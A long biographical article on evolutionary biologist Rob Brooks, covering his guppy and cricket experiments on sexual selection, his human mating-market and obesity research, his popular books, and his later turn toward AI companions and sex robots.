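# Rob Brooks: from the evolution of sex to artificial intimacy

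## Education, posts and leadership at UNSW

Rob Brooks is an evolutionary biologist and Scientia Professor of Evolution at UNSW Sydney (the University of New South Wales). He became known for experiments on how guppies and crickets court and choose mates, and later applied the same ideas to people. He now also studies AI companions, the chatbots that people use as friends, confidants or romantic partners. He is not Rodney Brooks, the Australian roboticist who co-founded iRobot.

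Social behaviour connects Brooks's work on fish with his work on chatbots. People befriend, court and grow attached to one another through habits far older than computers, and a machine that can hold a conversation may trigger the same habits. Live Science's short contributor profile, *Rob Brooks*, describes this meeting of old behaviour and new technology as the subject of his second book. The publisher's summary of Brooks's *Artificial Intimacy* (2021) goes further, claiming that existing AI systems can already learn and exploit people's social needs. Evolutionary biology is useful here because it has a well-developed theory of why animals signal, choose and sometimes exploit each other. It explains much less about how the software works, which is also outside Brooks's training as a zoologist.

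### Sexual selection and its costs

Four terms run through his work, and the guppy, a small bright fish common in home aquariums, will do to explain them all.

Sexual selection is selection that arises because some individuals win more or better mates, or more fertilisations, than others of their sex. In 1871, Darwin described two main routes to it: competition among members of one sex, and choice by members of the other. Choice is especially important in guppies. Fresh Science's *What Females Want* explains that the males display their colour patterns almost constantly and the females choose among them. Mate choice is behaviour that makes an animal or person more likely to mate with some partners than with others. A female guppy who glides towards an orange male and ignores a drab one is exercising mate choice, whether or not she knows she has a preference.

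Male guppies can also skip courtship and thrust at an uninterested female, which biologists call sneak copulation. The male may gain offspring this way, while the female loses some control over who fathers hers. This is sexual conflict, a clash between the evolutionary interests of males and females over mating and reproduction. Brooks and Jennions (1999), in *The dark side of sexual selection*, explain why such conflict can leave females worse off. A male who outsignals or outfights his rivals mates with more females, so he can father more young than they do even if his behaviour lowers the number each female produces. If a pushy male mates with four females and his harassment cuts each brood from ten to eight, he sires 32 young, while a gentler rival with two mates sires 20. If sons inherit the pushiness, it will spread, even though each female who mated with the pushy male lost two offspring.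 Selection does not favour the harm itself, which is a by-product of competition among males.

The last term is the life-history trade-off, which means spending limited energy on one part of life, such as courtship, at the expense of another, such as survival. A male guppy who displays all day has less energy for growth and repair. In much of his animal research, Brooks has studied how large such losses are and which individuals bear them.

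### From Johannesburg to Townsville

Brooks was born in South Africa and took both his bachelor's degree and his PhD at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) in Johannesburg, according to a biographical note that Fresh Science published in 2001, when he was 31. His student research used fish from a stream in Durban, and he came to Australia in 1997, after finishing his doctorate. A later article from Johannesburg's *Saturday Star*, on IOL, wrongly says that he travelled from Australia to Wits after high school and then moved "back" to Sydney. The same article quotes him as saying he chose Wits because it had the best reputation for evolution at the time. This may well be right, but the error about his move makes the article a less reliable source.

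For his doctoral thesis, *Sexual selection by female choice in guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* (January 1996), Brooks studied a feral population, the wild-living descendants of introduced fish. He wanted to know which male ornaments females use to choose mates, whether fighting and sneaking among males override those choices, and whether a female's preferences change with the males she has already seen or with the choices of other females. Some of the work was correlational, but he also altered males' colouring and watched whether females treated them differently, which is better evidence that the colour itself matters. Orange was the best predictor of a male's success, and black spots apparently made the orange easier to see.

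Brooks wrote several of his early papers with Neil Caithness, a colleague in the Wits zoology department. Several appeared in 1995, in journals ranging from the *South African Journal of Science* to the *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*. *Intersexual and intrasexual selection, sneak copulation and male ornamentation in guppies* (Brooks and Caithness, 1999) shows how they worked and what worried them. Guppy researchers usually judged a male's attractiveness by counting how often females turned or swam towards him. An observer could easily mistake an arbitrary movement for sexual interest, and even real interest matters to evolution only if it leads to offspring.

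To check this, Brooks and Caithness put two males and two virgin females in a ten-litre tank for a week and scored the females' responses on the first two mornings. Sons in this population look very like their fathers, especially in the size, shape and position of their orange spots, so five or six months after the birth the researchers could tell by eye which male had sired which son. The females' early responses predicted which male would father sons, while sneaking and fighting made no noticeable difference. Brooks and Caithness acknowledged that the method missed males who sired only daughters. They also noted that using virgin females may have made sneaking look less important than it is, since sneaking works best with females who are unwilling to mate. Still, they were right to ask whether an easily measured response predicts the outcome that matters, and the same question applies to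 studies in which people report how they feel about a chatbot.

The two men thanked John Endler, an evolutionary biologist well known for his research on guppy colour patterns, among others, for comments on drafts. By the time the paper came out, Brooks had joined Endler's laboratory at James Cook University in Townsville, north Queensland, where he began a postdoctoral fellowship in 1997. He stayed in Townsville until he moved to Sydney. It is less clear what he did in the months between the thesis and the fellowship.

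After studying which males the females preferred at Wits, Brooks went on in Townsville to study how much of the males' appeal and the females' taste passes from parent to offspring. Fresh Science describes the main experiment on females. He mated each of 44 males with three females, producing 132 families of known parentage, and spent a year testing 300 of the daughters. If sisters resemble each other more than unrelated females do, some of the variation is probably inherited.

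Brooks and Endler published two papers in the journal *Evolution* in 2001. In *Direct and indirect sexual selection and quantitative genetics of male traits*, they estimated how strongly female choice acts on each male ornament and how much it indirectly changes other traits affected by the same or linked genes. In *Female guppies agree to differ*, they studied variation among females, who shared some preferences but not others. Brooks had also published a paper of his own in *Nature* in 2000, *Negative genetic correlation between male sexual attractiveness and survival*, which found that genes for attractiveness in male guppies are associated with lower survival.

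### The Sex Lab and the research centre

In January 2001 Brooks joined UNSW's School of Biological Science as a lecturer in evolution, ecology and genetics. He had a research group from the start, and it first planned to study how female choice affects the evolution of the X and Y chromosomes. The plan involved fieldwork in Trinidad and Venezuela, where guppies are native, and in north Queensland, where they have gone feral. A paper on the guppy Y chromosome, with Erik Postma as first author, followed in 2011.

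Brooks calls his research group the Sex Lab, and on a university page he describes himself as "an evolutionary biologist who thinks about sex for a living". His UNSW staff profile, *Scientia Professor Robert Brooks*, lists guppies, field crickets and mice as the main animals studied, alongside projects on people. The work on crickets began early in his time at UNSW. By 2009 the group was also publishing on human bodies and attractiveness, and income inequality became a regular theme in the following decade. He funds most of this work with grants for basic research, chiefly from the Discovery program of the Australian Research Council (ARC), the government's main funder of research outside medicine. The interests listed in his profile extend well beyond mating to obesity, ageing, feminism and the purpose of rock music. They suggest he was already inclined to apply evolutionary explanations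 in other people's fields.

The first of his honours was a New South Wales Tall Poppy award from the Australian Institute of Policy and Science (AIPS) in 2005. The awards go to younger scientists who do good research and explain it to the public. AIPS's *Dr Rob Brooks* highlights his studies of the drawbacks of attractiveness, including a shorter life, and of the links between sexual attraction, diet, genes and ageing. It also gives his rank in 2009, so some of the research it describes may be later than the award.

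In 2007 UNSW set up the Evolution & Ecology Research Centre, with Brooks as founder and director. Its first new appointment was Russell Bonduriansky, who later published with Brooks on why males and females age differently and is now the centre's deputy director for its graduate program. The centre's purpose is to bring together people whom the university's structure keeps apart. On the centre's *About us* page, Angela Moles, a later director, counts more than fifty academics and independent research fellows and more than eighty postgraduates from three schools, which cover biology and earth sciences, biotechnology, and mathematics and statistics. The centre gives seed money to new collaborations, runs a graduate program and does public outreach. It aims to be among the world's fifty best groups in the field and the best place for research training outside Europe and North America.

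It is hard to judge how much of this is Brooks's doing, since Moles was describing the centre under her leadership. Brooks founded it and presumably made the original case for bringing ecologists and evolutionary biologists together in one centre. A third aim, to be the first place science journalists call, certainly suits him.

Brooks was still director of the UNSW Evolution & Ecology Research Centre when the university picked him to lead its Grand Challenges Program, around 2015. UNSW still described him as the centre's director on the program's website after the program's first theme had closed in 2017. UNSW Press, which published both his books in Australia, writes in the past tense that he "founded and directed" the centre, so his directorship probably ended between 2017 and the early 2020s. His staff profile still lists him as director, but according to the centre's *Our people* page,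 the director is now Lee Rollins, a geneticist who had worked with Brooks on the guppy Y chromosome. The page lists Brooks as a Scientia Professor and ordinary member.

Brooks received his main scientific honour, the Fenner Medal, in 2010. The Australian Academy of Science awards it to younger researchers in biology outside the biomedical sciences. In *Career awards*, the Academy says it chose him for combining evolution, genetics, ecology and behaviour to explain how sex differences evolve. It mentions his work on sex chromosomes, ageing, extinction risk and the genetic benefits of choosing a mate. It also credits him with having "fundamentally changed the way scientists and the public think" about sex, death and diet, a claim that would be difficult to test. In UNSW's *Sex and evolution* (2010), Brooks argued that males and females tend to maximise their evolutionary success in very different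 ways, so selection pushes the sexes apart in most traits. He said the one overall goal of his career was to understand those differences and their consequences.

He was by then Professor of Evolution, up from associate professor the year before, and held a Queen Elizabeth II Fellowship from the ARC. He later became a Scientia Professor, a title UNSW gives to professors with outstanding research records. The Academy's 2010 list uses the title for another UNSW medallist, the engineer Aibing Yu, but not for Brooks. He had it by the time of his Grand Challenges appointment, so he received it between 2010 and about 2015.

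### The Grand Challenges Program

UNSW set up the Grand Challenges program to take a leading part in public debate about large social problems. UNSW's *Experts appointed to drive Grand Challenges* named Brooks as Academic Lead, responsible for directing the whole program. Under him, individual researchers led each theme, with the climate scientist Matthew England on Climate Change and the refugee lawyer Jane McAdam on Refugees and Migrants. The best evidence for when Brooks started is the first theme, Climate Change, which ran from 2015 to 2017.

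In this role, Brooks planned a year-round schedule of debates, public events, residencies and policy groups, with up to six themes running at once. He also wanted to train UNSW researchers to speak to large audiences. UNSW's *August Update* from 2017 lists two events at the Sydney Opera House, one on refugees and one on climate. The Inequality theme helped put on a lecture by Philip Alston, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extreme poverty.

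The program ended up smaller than planned. UNSW lists seven themes in all: the first two, then Inequality, Living with 21st Century Technology, Rapid Urbanisation, Trust, and Thriving in the Anthropocene. Its web pages from two points in the program each show three under way, half the number Brooks had hoped to run at once. Two of the themes are close to his own writing. His group was publishing on income inequality and sexual display by 2018, and *Artificial Intimacy* is about living with 21st-century technology. It is unclear whether the program led him to these subjects or he influenced the program to include them.

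In July 2020, while Brooks was still Academic Lead, UNSW announced Thriving in the Anthropocene as the seventh and final challenge (UNSW, 2020). He spoke of the previous summer's bushfires, the pandemic and the financial troubles of Australian universities, and said he wanted the conversations to convey "modest optimism". He also said that each challenge had built networks that would outlast its funding.

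## Experiments on attractiveness in guppies, crickets and people

### The cost of being an attractive guppy

In *Nature* in 2000, Brooks reported that genes for attractiveness in male guppies were linked to lower survival in both juveniles and adult males. This negative genetic correlation means that the relatives of attractive males tended to die sooner than the relatives of drab ones, though any one attractive male could still live a long time.

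Genome Biology's *Beauty has its cost* (2000) gives two possible reasons. The same genes may make males attractive and shorten their lives, perhaps because making a lot of pigment uses energy that the fish needs elsewhere. Alternatively, the harm may come from neighbouring genes. Some colour genes sit on the Y chromosome, most of which, unlike other chromosomes, does not swap segments with a partner. A harmful gene near a colour gene therefore stays with it and spreads because females like the colour. If so, the colour itself does little harm, and a male with the same spots but without the harmful gene would live as long as other males.

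Results from other guppies were more favourable to attractive fathers. In *Sire attractiveness influences offspring performance in guppies*, Evans, Kelley and colleagues (2004) used fish descended from a Trinidadian river full of predators. They artificially inseminated each virgin female with a fixed amount of sperm from one male, so that she could not invest more in her brood because she found him attractive. In 52 families, the newborn young of fathers with more orange colouring took longer to catch with a hand net. The father's colour did not detectably affect how the young schooled or how fast they swam when a model bird passed overhead.

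The two results can both be true. Brooks studied a feral Queensland population and tracked survival into adulthood, while Evans and colleagues tested how well day-old fish avoided a net, as a proxy for survival. Genes that help a newborn escape might still shorten an adult's life. But the contrast is a good reason not to treat the 2000 finding as a general law that attractiveness reduces survival.

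### Crickets that call themselves to death

A male field cricket attracts females by calling, which takes a lot of energy. Biologists had often assumed that only males in good condition can keep up such a demanding display, so the best displayers should also live longest. Hunt, Brooks and colleagues (2004), in *High-quality male field crickets invest heavily in sexual display but die young*, tested this in the Australian species *Teleogryllus commodus* by varying the protein in the crickets' diet to change their condition. Young crickets and adult females lived longer on the high-protein diet, but adult males died sooner because they put more energy into calling early in adult life.

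ScienceBlog's *‘Casanova’ field crickets*, a copy of the university's announcement, describes males on high-, medium- and low-protein diets. The high-protein males called more in total than the low-protein males, despite their shorter lives. Males on the high and medium diets lost a larger share of their body weight with each night's calling, whereas poorly fed males put off calling until later and kept their weight for longer. Luc Bussière, one of the researchers, said that time spent calling is the best predictor of mating success in this species, so a shorter life with more calling may have been a good evolutionary trade-off.

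The researchers controlled the crickets' food but not their calling, so it is an inference that calling led to the males' early deaths. It is more convincing because females, which do not call, lived longer on the same food, which is evidence against the idea that so much protein is simply bad for crickets. However, "high-quality" here means well fed. The cricket study shows how a male uses his resources once he has them, whereas the guppy study was about inherited differences.

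In *Condition Dependence of Male Life Span and Calling Effort*, Judge, Ting and Gwynne (2008) ran a similar diet experiment on a field cricket and got a different result. Their best-fed males called the most, and the high- and medium-condition males outlived those in low condition. The differences in calling appeared only as the males aged, so these crickets may not have exhausted themselves early in life. Hunt and colleagues had already argued that the link between display and lifespan can be positive or negative depending on local conditions such as food, and had warned other biologists against using a long life as a measure of evolutionary success.

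### Is an attractive mate worth it?

If being attractive harms males, mating with attractive males may also harm females. A mate can affect a female directly in her own lifetime, for example by injuring her or providing food. She can also benefit indirectly through her offspring, for example if her sons inherit their father's attractiveness. Some theorists had argued that indirect benefits are too weak to make up for real direct harm. Testing this required measuring both over two generations.

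In *The Indirect Benefits of Mating with Attractive Males Outweigh the Direct Costs* (2005), Head, Hunt and colleagues, with Brooks as senior author, sorted male house crickets by attractiveness in a two-round tournament. In each round, a male met a new female, and the researchers recorded how soon she mounted him, then separated the pair before he could transfer sperm. Males that females mounted quickly in both rounds became the attractive group, and those that females avoided in both became the unattractive group. A female cricket has to climb onto the male for mating to happen, so this measures his appeal more directly than the size of an ornament would.

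The team then assigned 40 females to attractive males, 40 to unattractive males and 40 to live alone. Each mated female got a new male of the same type every week. The solitary females lived longest, and those with attractive males died soonest. But the sons of attractive males were more than twice as likely to mate when the researchers tested them with a female.

Whether the sons made up for the cost depends on the measure used. The two groups of mated females had about the same number of grandchildren, so by that measure the costs and benefits cancelled out. But the females with attractive males had a higher intrinsic rate of increase, which also accounts for how quickly generations follow one another. If two females each have a hundred grandchildren, but one family takes four months to produce them and the other takes five, the faster family has the higher rate. In the experiment, females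 with attractive males put more effort into reproduction in the first week, laying eggs about 9% wider.

The paper's title is a little stronger than its results. Head and colleagues write that the benefits "may" outweigh the costs. They prefer the rate measure because wild crickets probably die young and older females lay fewer eggs, which makes early breeding valuable. They acknowledge that a study of two bird species found that lifetime reproductive success was the better guide to long-term genetic contribution, although that study did not measure offspring quality.

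The experiment also did not require females to search for a mate or allow them to escape the one they had, and it did not test how well the sons fought rivals or called females from a distance. Attractive males of this species also tend to be good fighters, so the experiment may have underestimated the benefit of having attractive sons.

### Finding the traits that selection acts on together

A tournament measures a male's overall appeal but doesn't show which traits produce it. Brooks worked on that problem with Mark Blows, an evolutionary geneticist at the University of Queensland. Nonlinear selection favours the middle of a trait's range (stabilising selection) or both ends of it (disruptive selection), and a 2001 review had found little evidence of strong nonlinear selection in natural populations. In *Measuring Nonlinear Selection* (2003), Blows and Brooks argued that biologists were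 missing much of it because they looked at traits one at a time.

The usual model of fitness is:

w = α + Σ βᵢzᵢ + ½ ΣΣ γᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ

Here w is relative fitness, α is a constant and each z is a trait, measured in standard deviations from the average. Each β is a slope that shows whether more of a trait is better. The γ terms describe curvature. For a single trait, a negative γ means fitness bends downwards on either side, and a positive γ means it bends upwards. The terms with two different subscripts, such as γ₁₂, show whether one trait's effect on fitness depends on the other trait.

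An invented example shows why those mixed terms matter. Suppose selection acts on two traits in a male fish, tail length and orange area, and all the slopes are zero. Both diagonal entries of γ are −0.1, and both off-diagonal entries are 0.3. A biologist who reads only the diagonal will report weak stabilising selection on each trait. A male with average orange area and a tail one standard deviation longer than average does lose 0.05 in fitness.

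A male who is one standard deviation above average on both traits loses 0.05 for each but gains 0.3 from the combination, so he ends up 0.2 ahead. A male who is one standard deviation below average on both also ends up 0.2 ahead, since the product of two negatives is positive. A mismatched male, with a long tail and little orange, falls 0.4 behind. Selection is strongly against mismatches, and it favours both extremes among males whose traits match.

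The method finds those directions by rotating the axes. It replaces tail and orange with "tail plus orange" and "tail minus orange", and the mixed term vanishes on these new axes. The curvatures along them are the eigenvalues of γ, here 0.2 and −0.4. The positive one marks disruptive selection on the sum. The negative one marks stabilising selection on the difference, four times as strong as the diagonal entries suggest. The same method works for more traits, with longer arithmetic. Upward curvature counts as disruptive selection only if the low point lies within the range of real animals. Here it lies at the average.

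Blows and Brooks applied this method to data on 251 male guppies from Brooks's earlier work with Endler. In each trial a female could spend time near any of six males, and the researchers had measured four kinds of colouring on every male. The individual traits showed almost no curvature, with an average of 0.014. After rotation, one combination of traits had a curvature of 0.132, more than nine times as large. This combination contrasted orange and black with iridescence and fuzzy black, which fits the idea that a female responds to the whole pattern.

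They also reanalysed 19 published data sets. The median size of the strongest curvature was 0.37 for single traits and 0.55 for rotated axes, so earlier studies had underestimated nonlinear selection by a factor of about 1.5. The rotated value was larger in all 19 cases, but it can never be smaller than the value for the best single trait, because rotation finds the direction of greatest curvature. So the evidence lies in the size of the gap, and some of that may be noise, because errors in an estimated matrix tend to exaggerate its most extreme eigenvalues. Blows and Brooks could not test the 19 results for significance without the original measurements, and they warned that rotation does not improve poor data.

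Standard statistical software leaves out the factor of ½, so a researcher has to double the squared-term coefficients to get the diagonal of γ. Stinchcombe, Agrawal, Blows and two colleagues wrote to the researchers behind recent papers in *Evolution* and reported in *Estimating Nonlinear Selection Gradients Using Quadratic Regression Coefficients* (2008) that 25 of the 32 whose method they could establish had not doubled the coefficients. If the −0.1 in the invented example were raw software output, the true diagonal would be −0.2 and the eigenvalues 0.1 and −0.5. The same correction would double the guppy curvatures but would not change which combination ranked first.

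### Three ways to be attractive

A model with only squares and products can describe only one peak, bowl or saddle. In *Exploring Complex Fitness Surfaces* (2003), Blows, Brooks and Kraft fitted a more flexible surface to guppy attractiveness and found three peaks. These correspond roughly to males with a lot of orange, a lot of iridescence or large tails. If females find several quite different kinds of male attractive, selection may help keep male guppies as varied as they are.

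It may also make attractiveness hard to breed for, as Brooks's group found. Hall, Lindholm and Brooks (2004), in *Direct selection on male attractiveness and female preference*, bred guppies for three generations. They bred some lines from the males that females visited most, some from the males that females visited least, and some from the females with the strongest preference for popular males. Control lines had no selection.

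The expected change in a trait is the strength of selection multiplied by the trait's heritability, the share of its variation that parents pass on. Selection on the males totalled about 0.97 standard deviations, and earlier estimates of heritability in this population were 0.35 and 0.60, so attractiveness should have shifted by between 0.34 and 0.58 standard deviations. Instead it shifted by 0.03 or less, and on average in the opposite direction to selection.

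The shortfall was hard to attribute to chance, even though there were only two lines of each kind and counting a female's visits is a noisy way to measure a male's attractiveness. Hall and colleagues suggest that different lines may have evolved toward different combinations of attractive traits. They also found that females in the lines bred for unattractive males had the most young, so genes that make sons attractive may make daughters less fertile. Either way, a choosy female guppy may gain less from having attractive sons than the heritability estimates would lead us to expect. This seriously complicates the argument that Head and colleagues made about crickets a year later.

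### The same questions about people

Fresh Science suggested in 2001 that researchers might adapt Brooks's guppy methods to humans. Brooks, Shelly, Jordan and Dixson (2015) did something similar in *The multivariate evolution of female body shape in an artificial digital ecosystem*. They let drawings of women's bodies evolve. People judged the drawings, and the ones they found attractive supplied the next generation, with some variation. This method allows many features to change together, which is an advantage over asking about one feature, such as the ratio of waist to hips. Blows and Brooks had made the same point about guppy colours.

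The drawings evolved in the sense that selection changed a population of copies, but the selection came from the tastes of people alive now. An experiment like this can measure those tastes in detail, but it can't show how far people inherited them or picked them up from advertising, or whether women with the favoured shape have more children.

Much of Brooks's later human work, often with the psychologist Khandis Blake, is about the mating market, the local supply of and demand for partners, which is shaped by sex ratio, income and inequality. If a town has 100 single men and 80 single women, all looking for a partner of the other sex, at least 20 men will be left without one. If women prefer men who earn more than they do, competition gets harder when women's pay rises, because fewer men qualify, and when the gap between rich and poor men is wide, because more men are near the bottom.

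Brooks, Russo-Batterham and Blake (2022) applied this reasoning to incels in *Incel Activity on Social Media Linked to Local Mating Ecology*, published in *Psychological Science*. Incels, short for "involuntary celibates", are people, mostly young men, who say they want a sexual or romantic partner and cannot get one. They often identify with an online subculture in which hostility to women is common. The researchers used the locations of Twitter posts in the United States and found that posts with incel vocabulary, and posts about incels, were more common where men outnumbered women, few women were single, incomes were unequal and women earned nearly as much as men.

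The market account predicts this, but the comparison is between places, so it does not establish that the men who wrote the posts were the ones who had failed to find partners locally. A town with many more men than women may also have an unusual mix of jobs and ages, or many recent arrivals with few friends, and any of these could affect what people post.

*Partner preferences for resources adapt to income and gender economic inequality*, a 2026 *PNAS* paper by Murphy, Harmon-Jones and colleagues including Brooks and Blake, concerns what people want rather than how they behave online. Preferences can adapt because people adjust to their circumstances or because natural selection shapes them over many generations, and evidence that people adjust is not by itself evidence of selection. People may also say they want a rich partner but marry someone kind, so stated preferences need a check like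 the one Brooks and Caithness made on guppies, when they tested whether a female's early responses predicted who fathered her young.

### Can such studies show an evolved cause?

The main objection to this work is that correlations across places and stated preferences do not establish evolved causes. In a country where women earn little, a woman who wants a husband with money may be following an evolved tendency to seek resources when they are scarce, or she may have noticed that she will need the money. Both explanations predict the same questionnaire answers and the same differences between places, so researchers cannot use these findings to tell which is correct.

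Brooks has raised this problem himself as a critic. In 2017 he and three other researchers wrote *Inconsistent with the data*, a reply to a theory that links climate to aggression. They objected that the theory's support depended on "the wrong kind of latitude". His publication list at UNSW also includes work in which he and his colleagues tried to go beyond correlation. One approach is to test rival explanations against each other. In 2018 they reported that women's sexualised self-presentation on social media rises with income inequality but not with gender inequality, which rules out one explanation.

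Brooks and Blake have also published evidence against one of their own ideas. In 2021 they proposed a way to measure "gendered fitness interests", based on the idea that people's views on gender partly follow the evolutionary interests of their male and female relatives. In 2023, with two other colleagues, they reported that the number of close kin shaped attitudes to sex roles but gendered fitness interests did not, which shows that the theory can be tested.

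The best way to answer the objection is to run experiments. Luberti, Blake and Brooks (2022) varied how popular people were in an experimental dating setting, and found that the resulting change in mood influenced some of the men's social and political attitudes but none of the women's. Because the researchers controlled popularity, other differences between towns could not explain the result. This is good evidence that success with potential partners can affect what some men think. It is much harder to test whether the men inherited that response or learned it, since nobody can breed people for three generations as Hall and colleagues bred guppies.

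## From Sex, Genes and Rock 'n' Roll to Artificial Intimacy

### A publisher's nudge

Brooks had long wanted to write popular science when Stephen Pincock, a publisher at NewSouth, contacted him in early 2009. Pincock had heard about his research and wanted to commission science books. Brooks told the blogger EEG, in *Sex, Genes, and Rock 'N Roll* (2014), that he might never have started without Pincock's approach. He especially wanted to break the habit of treating behaviour as either cultural or biological, because he thought it kept biologists and social scientists from learning from one another.

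*Sex, Genes and Rock 'n' Roll* came out in 2011. Library Journal's article *Sex, Genes & Rock 'n' Roll* quotes his aim of showing how evolution is "taking its place alongside the studies of economics and culture". Brooks wanted evolution to complement economics rather than replace it, and his best-supported chapter depends on economics.

### Obesity and the price of protein

That chapter is about obesity. Brooks starts from the protein leverage hypothesis, which the nutrition researchers David Raubenheimer and Stephen Simpson put forward in 2005. They proposed that people tend to eat until they have had enough protein, so they eat more in total when their food contains less of it. Suppose a woman needs 1.5 megajoules of energy a day from protein. If protein supplies 15% of the energy in her diet, she eats 10 megajoules in all. If its share falls to 12.5%, she has to eat 12 megajoules to get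 the same protein, and the extra two come from fat and carbohydrate.

Brooks added the question of what protein costs. In *The price of protein*, Brooks, Simpson and Raubenheimer (2010) compared the prices of common supermarket foods with the energy they contained as protein, fat and carbohydrate. Prices rose with protein and fell with carbohydrate, while fat made no significant difference. Brooks gives figures in the book for 111 foods from his local supermarket and takeaway shops, which the economist Jason Collins (2011) quotes in *Evolution and obesity*. Each megajoule of protein added US$3.26 to the average price, and each megajoule of carbohydrate took 38 cents off.

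These figures compare different foods, so adding sugar to a particular food won't make it cheaper. But a shopper with little money will tend to buy bread, noodles and biscuits rather than fish, and will then need to eat more of them to get enough protein. This would help explain why obesity is common among poor people in rich countries.

Brooks also based a policy proposal on it. He estimated that a subsidy of 72 US cents per person per day would undo the rise in energy intake since the early 1970s, which he put at 1,600 kilojoules a day. He suggested subsidising lentils, lean meat and fish, cutting support for sugar and cereals, or taxing foods such as soft drinks. Collins doubted that the subsidy would work, because people might use their savings on fish to buy more ice cream, and producers might raise their prices and keep much of the money. He thought a sugar tax more promising but wanted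 randomised trials first. His objection is a good one, because the price data do not show how shoppers would respond to different prices.

Later research supports the first half of the argument better than the second. The University of Sydney's *‘Protein hunger’ drives overeating, large-scale population study shows* (2022) reports evidence for protein leverage in the diets of 9,341 Australians. A 2023 review, *Protein appetite as an integrator in the obesity system*, describes a similar pattern in American survey data. People who ate more ultra-processed food got a smaller share of their energy from protein, but they ate nearly the same amount of protein and more of everything else.

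The measured effect is weaker than in the invented example. *Evidence for protein leverage in a general population sample of children* describes its strength with an exponent, L, such that total energy intake is proportional to the protein share of the diet raised to the power L. If L is −1, people adjust how much they eat to keep their protein intake constant, and if it is 0, the protein share makes no difference. The estimate was −0.36 for children of about seven and a half and −0.25 at nearly sixteen. With an L of −0.36, a fall in protein from 15% to 12.5% of energy raises total intake by about 7%, not 20%. The children's energy intake was also not associated with their body mass index for their age. So there is good evidence that low-protein diets lead people to eat more, but less evidence that this explains who becomes fat.

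### Asia's missing women

Brooks's chapter on sex ratios is about the millions of girls missing from Asian populations, mainly because parents who wanted sons aborted female foetuses or neglected their daughters. He returned to the subject in a 2012 paper in *Evolutionary Psychology*.

Evolutionary biologists have a good explanation for why most animals produce about as many sons as daughters. If a generation of 120 men and 100 women has 200 children, the average woman has two and the average man about 1.7, so parents of daughters end up with more grandchildren. Any inherited tendency to have daughters will then spread until the numbers are even. The Trivers–Willard effect is an exception that applies when parents differ in wealth or condition. A rich man's son may father many children and a poor man's son none, while most daughters have some, so rich parents can have more grandchildren by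 favouring sons.

Brooks used this exception to explain son preference. He told EEG that many families in northwest India were behaving like extreme high-caste families because economic cues misled them. The theory predicts that son preference should be strongest among the elite. It's less clear that ordinary families who share the preference are responding to an evolved cue, since they could also be copying a prestigious custom or trying to avoid paying a dowry. Brooks would probably call this the either-or thinking he was writing against, but the two explanations imply different remedies.

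Publishers Weekly's *Sex, Genes & Rock ’n’ Roll* (2011) quotes Brooks's projection of 60 million excess men in India and China by 2020, which he thought would threaten order at home and stability abroad. Demographers can project the number of men fairly well, because the boys have already been born, but it is harder to predict how the men will behave. In an interview with the *Saturday Star*, on IOL, Brooks said that men resort to violence when polygamy, inequality and uneven sex ratios together leave them without partners. They may also become withdrawn and depressed. This reasoning later led to his study of incels.

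In 2014 he told EEG, more optimistically, that sons' poor prospects would probably take a generation to restore the value of daughters. Birth ratios have since become less skewed towards boys. *The stunning decline of the preference for having boys* (2025) reports that China's ratio fell from 117.8 boys per 100 girls in 2006 to 109.8 in 2024, and India's from 109.6 in 2010 to 106.8. The natural ratio is about 105. But China's ratio had peaked well before Brooks made his forecast, and India's national average is weak evidence about its northwest.

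More direct evidence supports the cause he proposed. VoxDev, which publishes summaries of development research, reports that women in Indian districts with more men than women want fewer sons. A 10% surplus of men of marriageable age lowers the ideal number of sons by about 0.3 and raises the ideal number of daughters by about as much.

### Rock music as sexual display

The title chapter is mostly conjecture. Brooks treats rock music as a form of courtship, much like the calling of male field crickets. Collins (2011), in *Brooks’s Sex, Genes & Rock ‘n’ Roll*, found this persuasive and cited Brian Jones of the Rolling Stones, who died at 27 after having four children with four women. An early death does not count against the theory if it comes with more descendants, as with the crickets.

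But Jones is one man, and he's memorable partly because his life fits the story so well. To test the idea, a researcher would have to compare the lifespans and numbers of children of many musicians with those of similar people who never joined a band. Even then, a musician's many lovers might result from fame and touring, which actors and athletes also experience. Brooks's chapter on rock stars has no support comparable to the experiments behind his account of crickets.

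### Reviews, prizes and columns

The reviews were mixed. In *Peer Review*, Mark Elgar, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Melbourne, called the book riveting and admired Brooks for choosing subjects that most people assume are cultural. Elgar recalled telling people in the early 1980s, after the furious reaction to E. O. Wilson's *Sociobiology*, that he wasn't much interested in applying his ideas to humans. *Publishers Weekly* said that others had already expressed most of Brooks's main ideas. It judged him best on sex ratios and weakest on rock music, and it seems right about the music. Its example of an old idea was that early humans' way of life gave us a taste for fatty food. This criticism is less fair, since Brooks's own argument was about the price of protein.

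In 2012 the book won the Science Writer Award at the first Queensland Literary Awards, as Books+Publishing's *NewSouth Books* (2012) records. The following year Brooks won a Eureka Prize, one of Australia's main science awards, for all his work in promoting public understanding of research. The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, counted 16 articles and 44 columns that he had written for it in two years, on subjects including atheism, lying and Miley Cyrus. He gave 99 interviews in the same period. The director of the Australian Museum compared him to Stephen Jay Gould, although Gould was a leading critic of evolutionary explanations of human behaviour.

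Brooks had few such doubts. In an article promoting the American edition, he suggested that evolutionary psychology could be the most important development in understanding behaviour since Freud (Brooks, 2012).

### How he came to write about technology

In 2014 Brooks told EEG that his next book would be about the conflicts inherent in sex and why they make family life "so ridiculously complicated". He had already written about this in an essay for his publisher NewSouth, *What I Think About When I Think About Sex*. He explained that biologists had come to see that even devoted parents have partly different interests, around the time economists were giving up the assumption that couples always act as one. He concluded that because a woman bears most of the burden of each child, she will often want fewer children than her partner does, so educating girls and giving women more power should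 slow population growth.

Brooks's next book, seven years later, was about machines. The dates suggest that his job had a lot to do with the change of subject, though the reason isn't clear. He was running UNSW's Grand Challenges program when it took up Living with 21st Century Technology. In UNSW Magazine's *The challenge of tech* (2017), he asked how smartphones had changed how people relate to each other. His colleagues in the discussion talked mostly about work, ethics and self-driving cars.

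The next topic was sex robots. At the 2018 Festival of Dangerous Ideas, Brooks sat on a panel that UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Sex robots have no taboos* lists as part of the same Grand Challenge. The panel discussed whether robots would make vulnerable people safer by satisfying unmet demand for sex, or whether childlike robots would make abuse seem normal. Brooks also chaired a talk by computer scientist Kate Devlin, whom UNSW Centre for Ideas quotes as saying she had found no evidence that sex robots lead to violence against women. Kathleen Richardson, who founded the Campaign Against Sex Robots, also spoke in the series and, according to UNSW's *Sex with robots*, argued that people shouldn't see AI as a substitute for human companionship. Brooks's program had staged much of the debate before he published his own view, which is closer to Devlin's.

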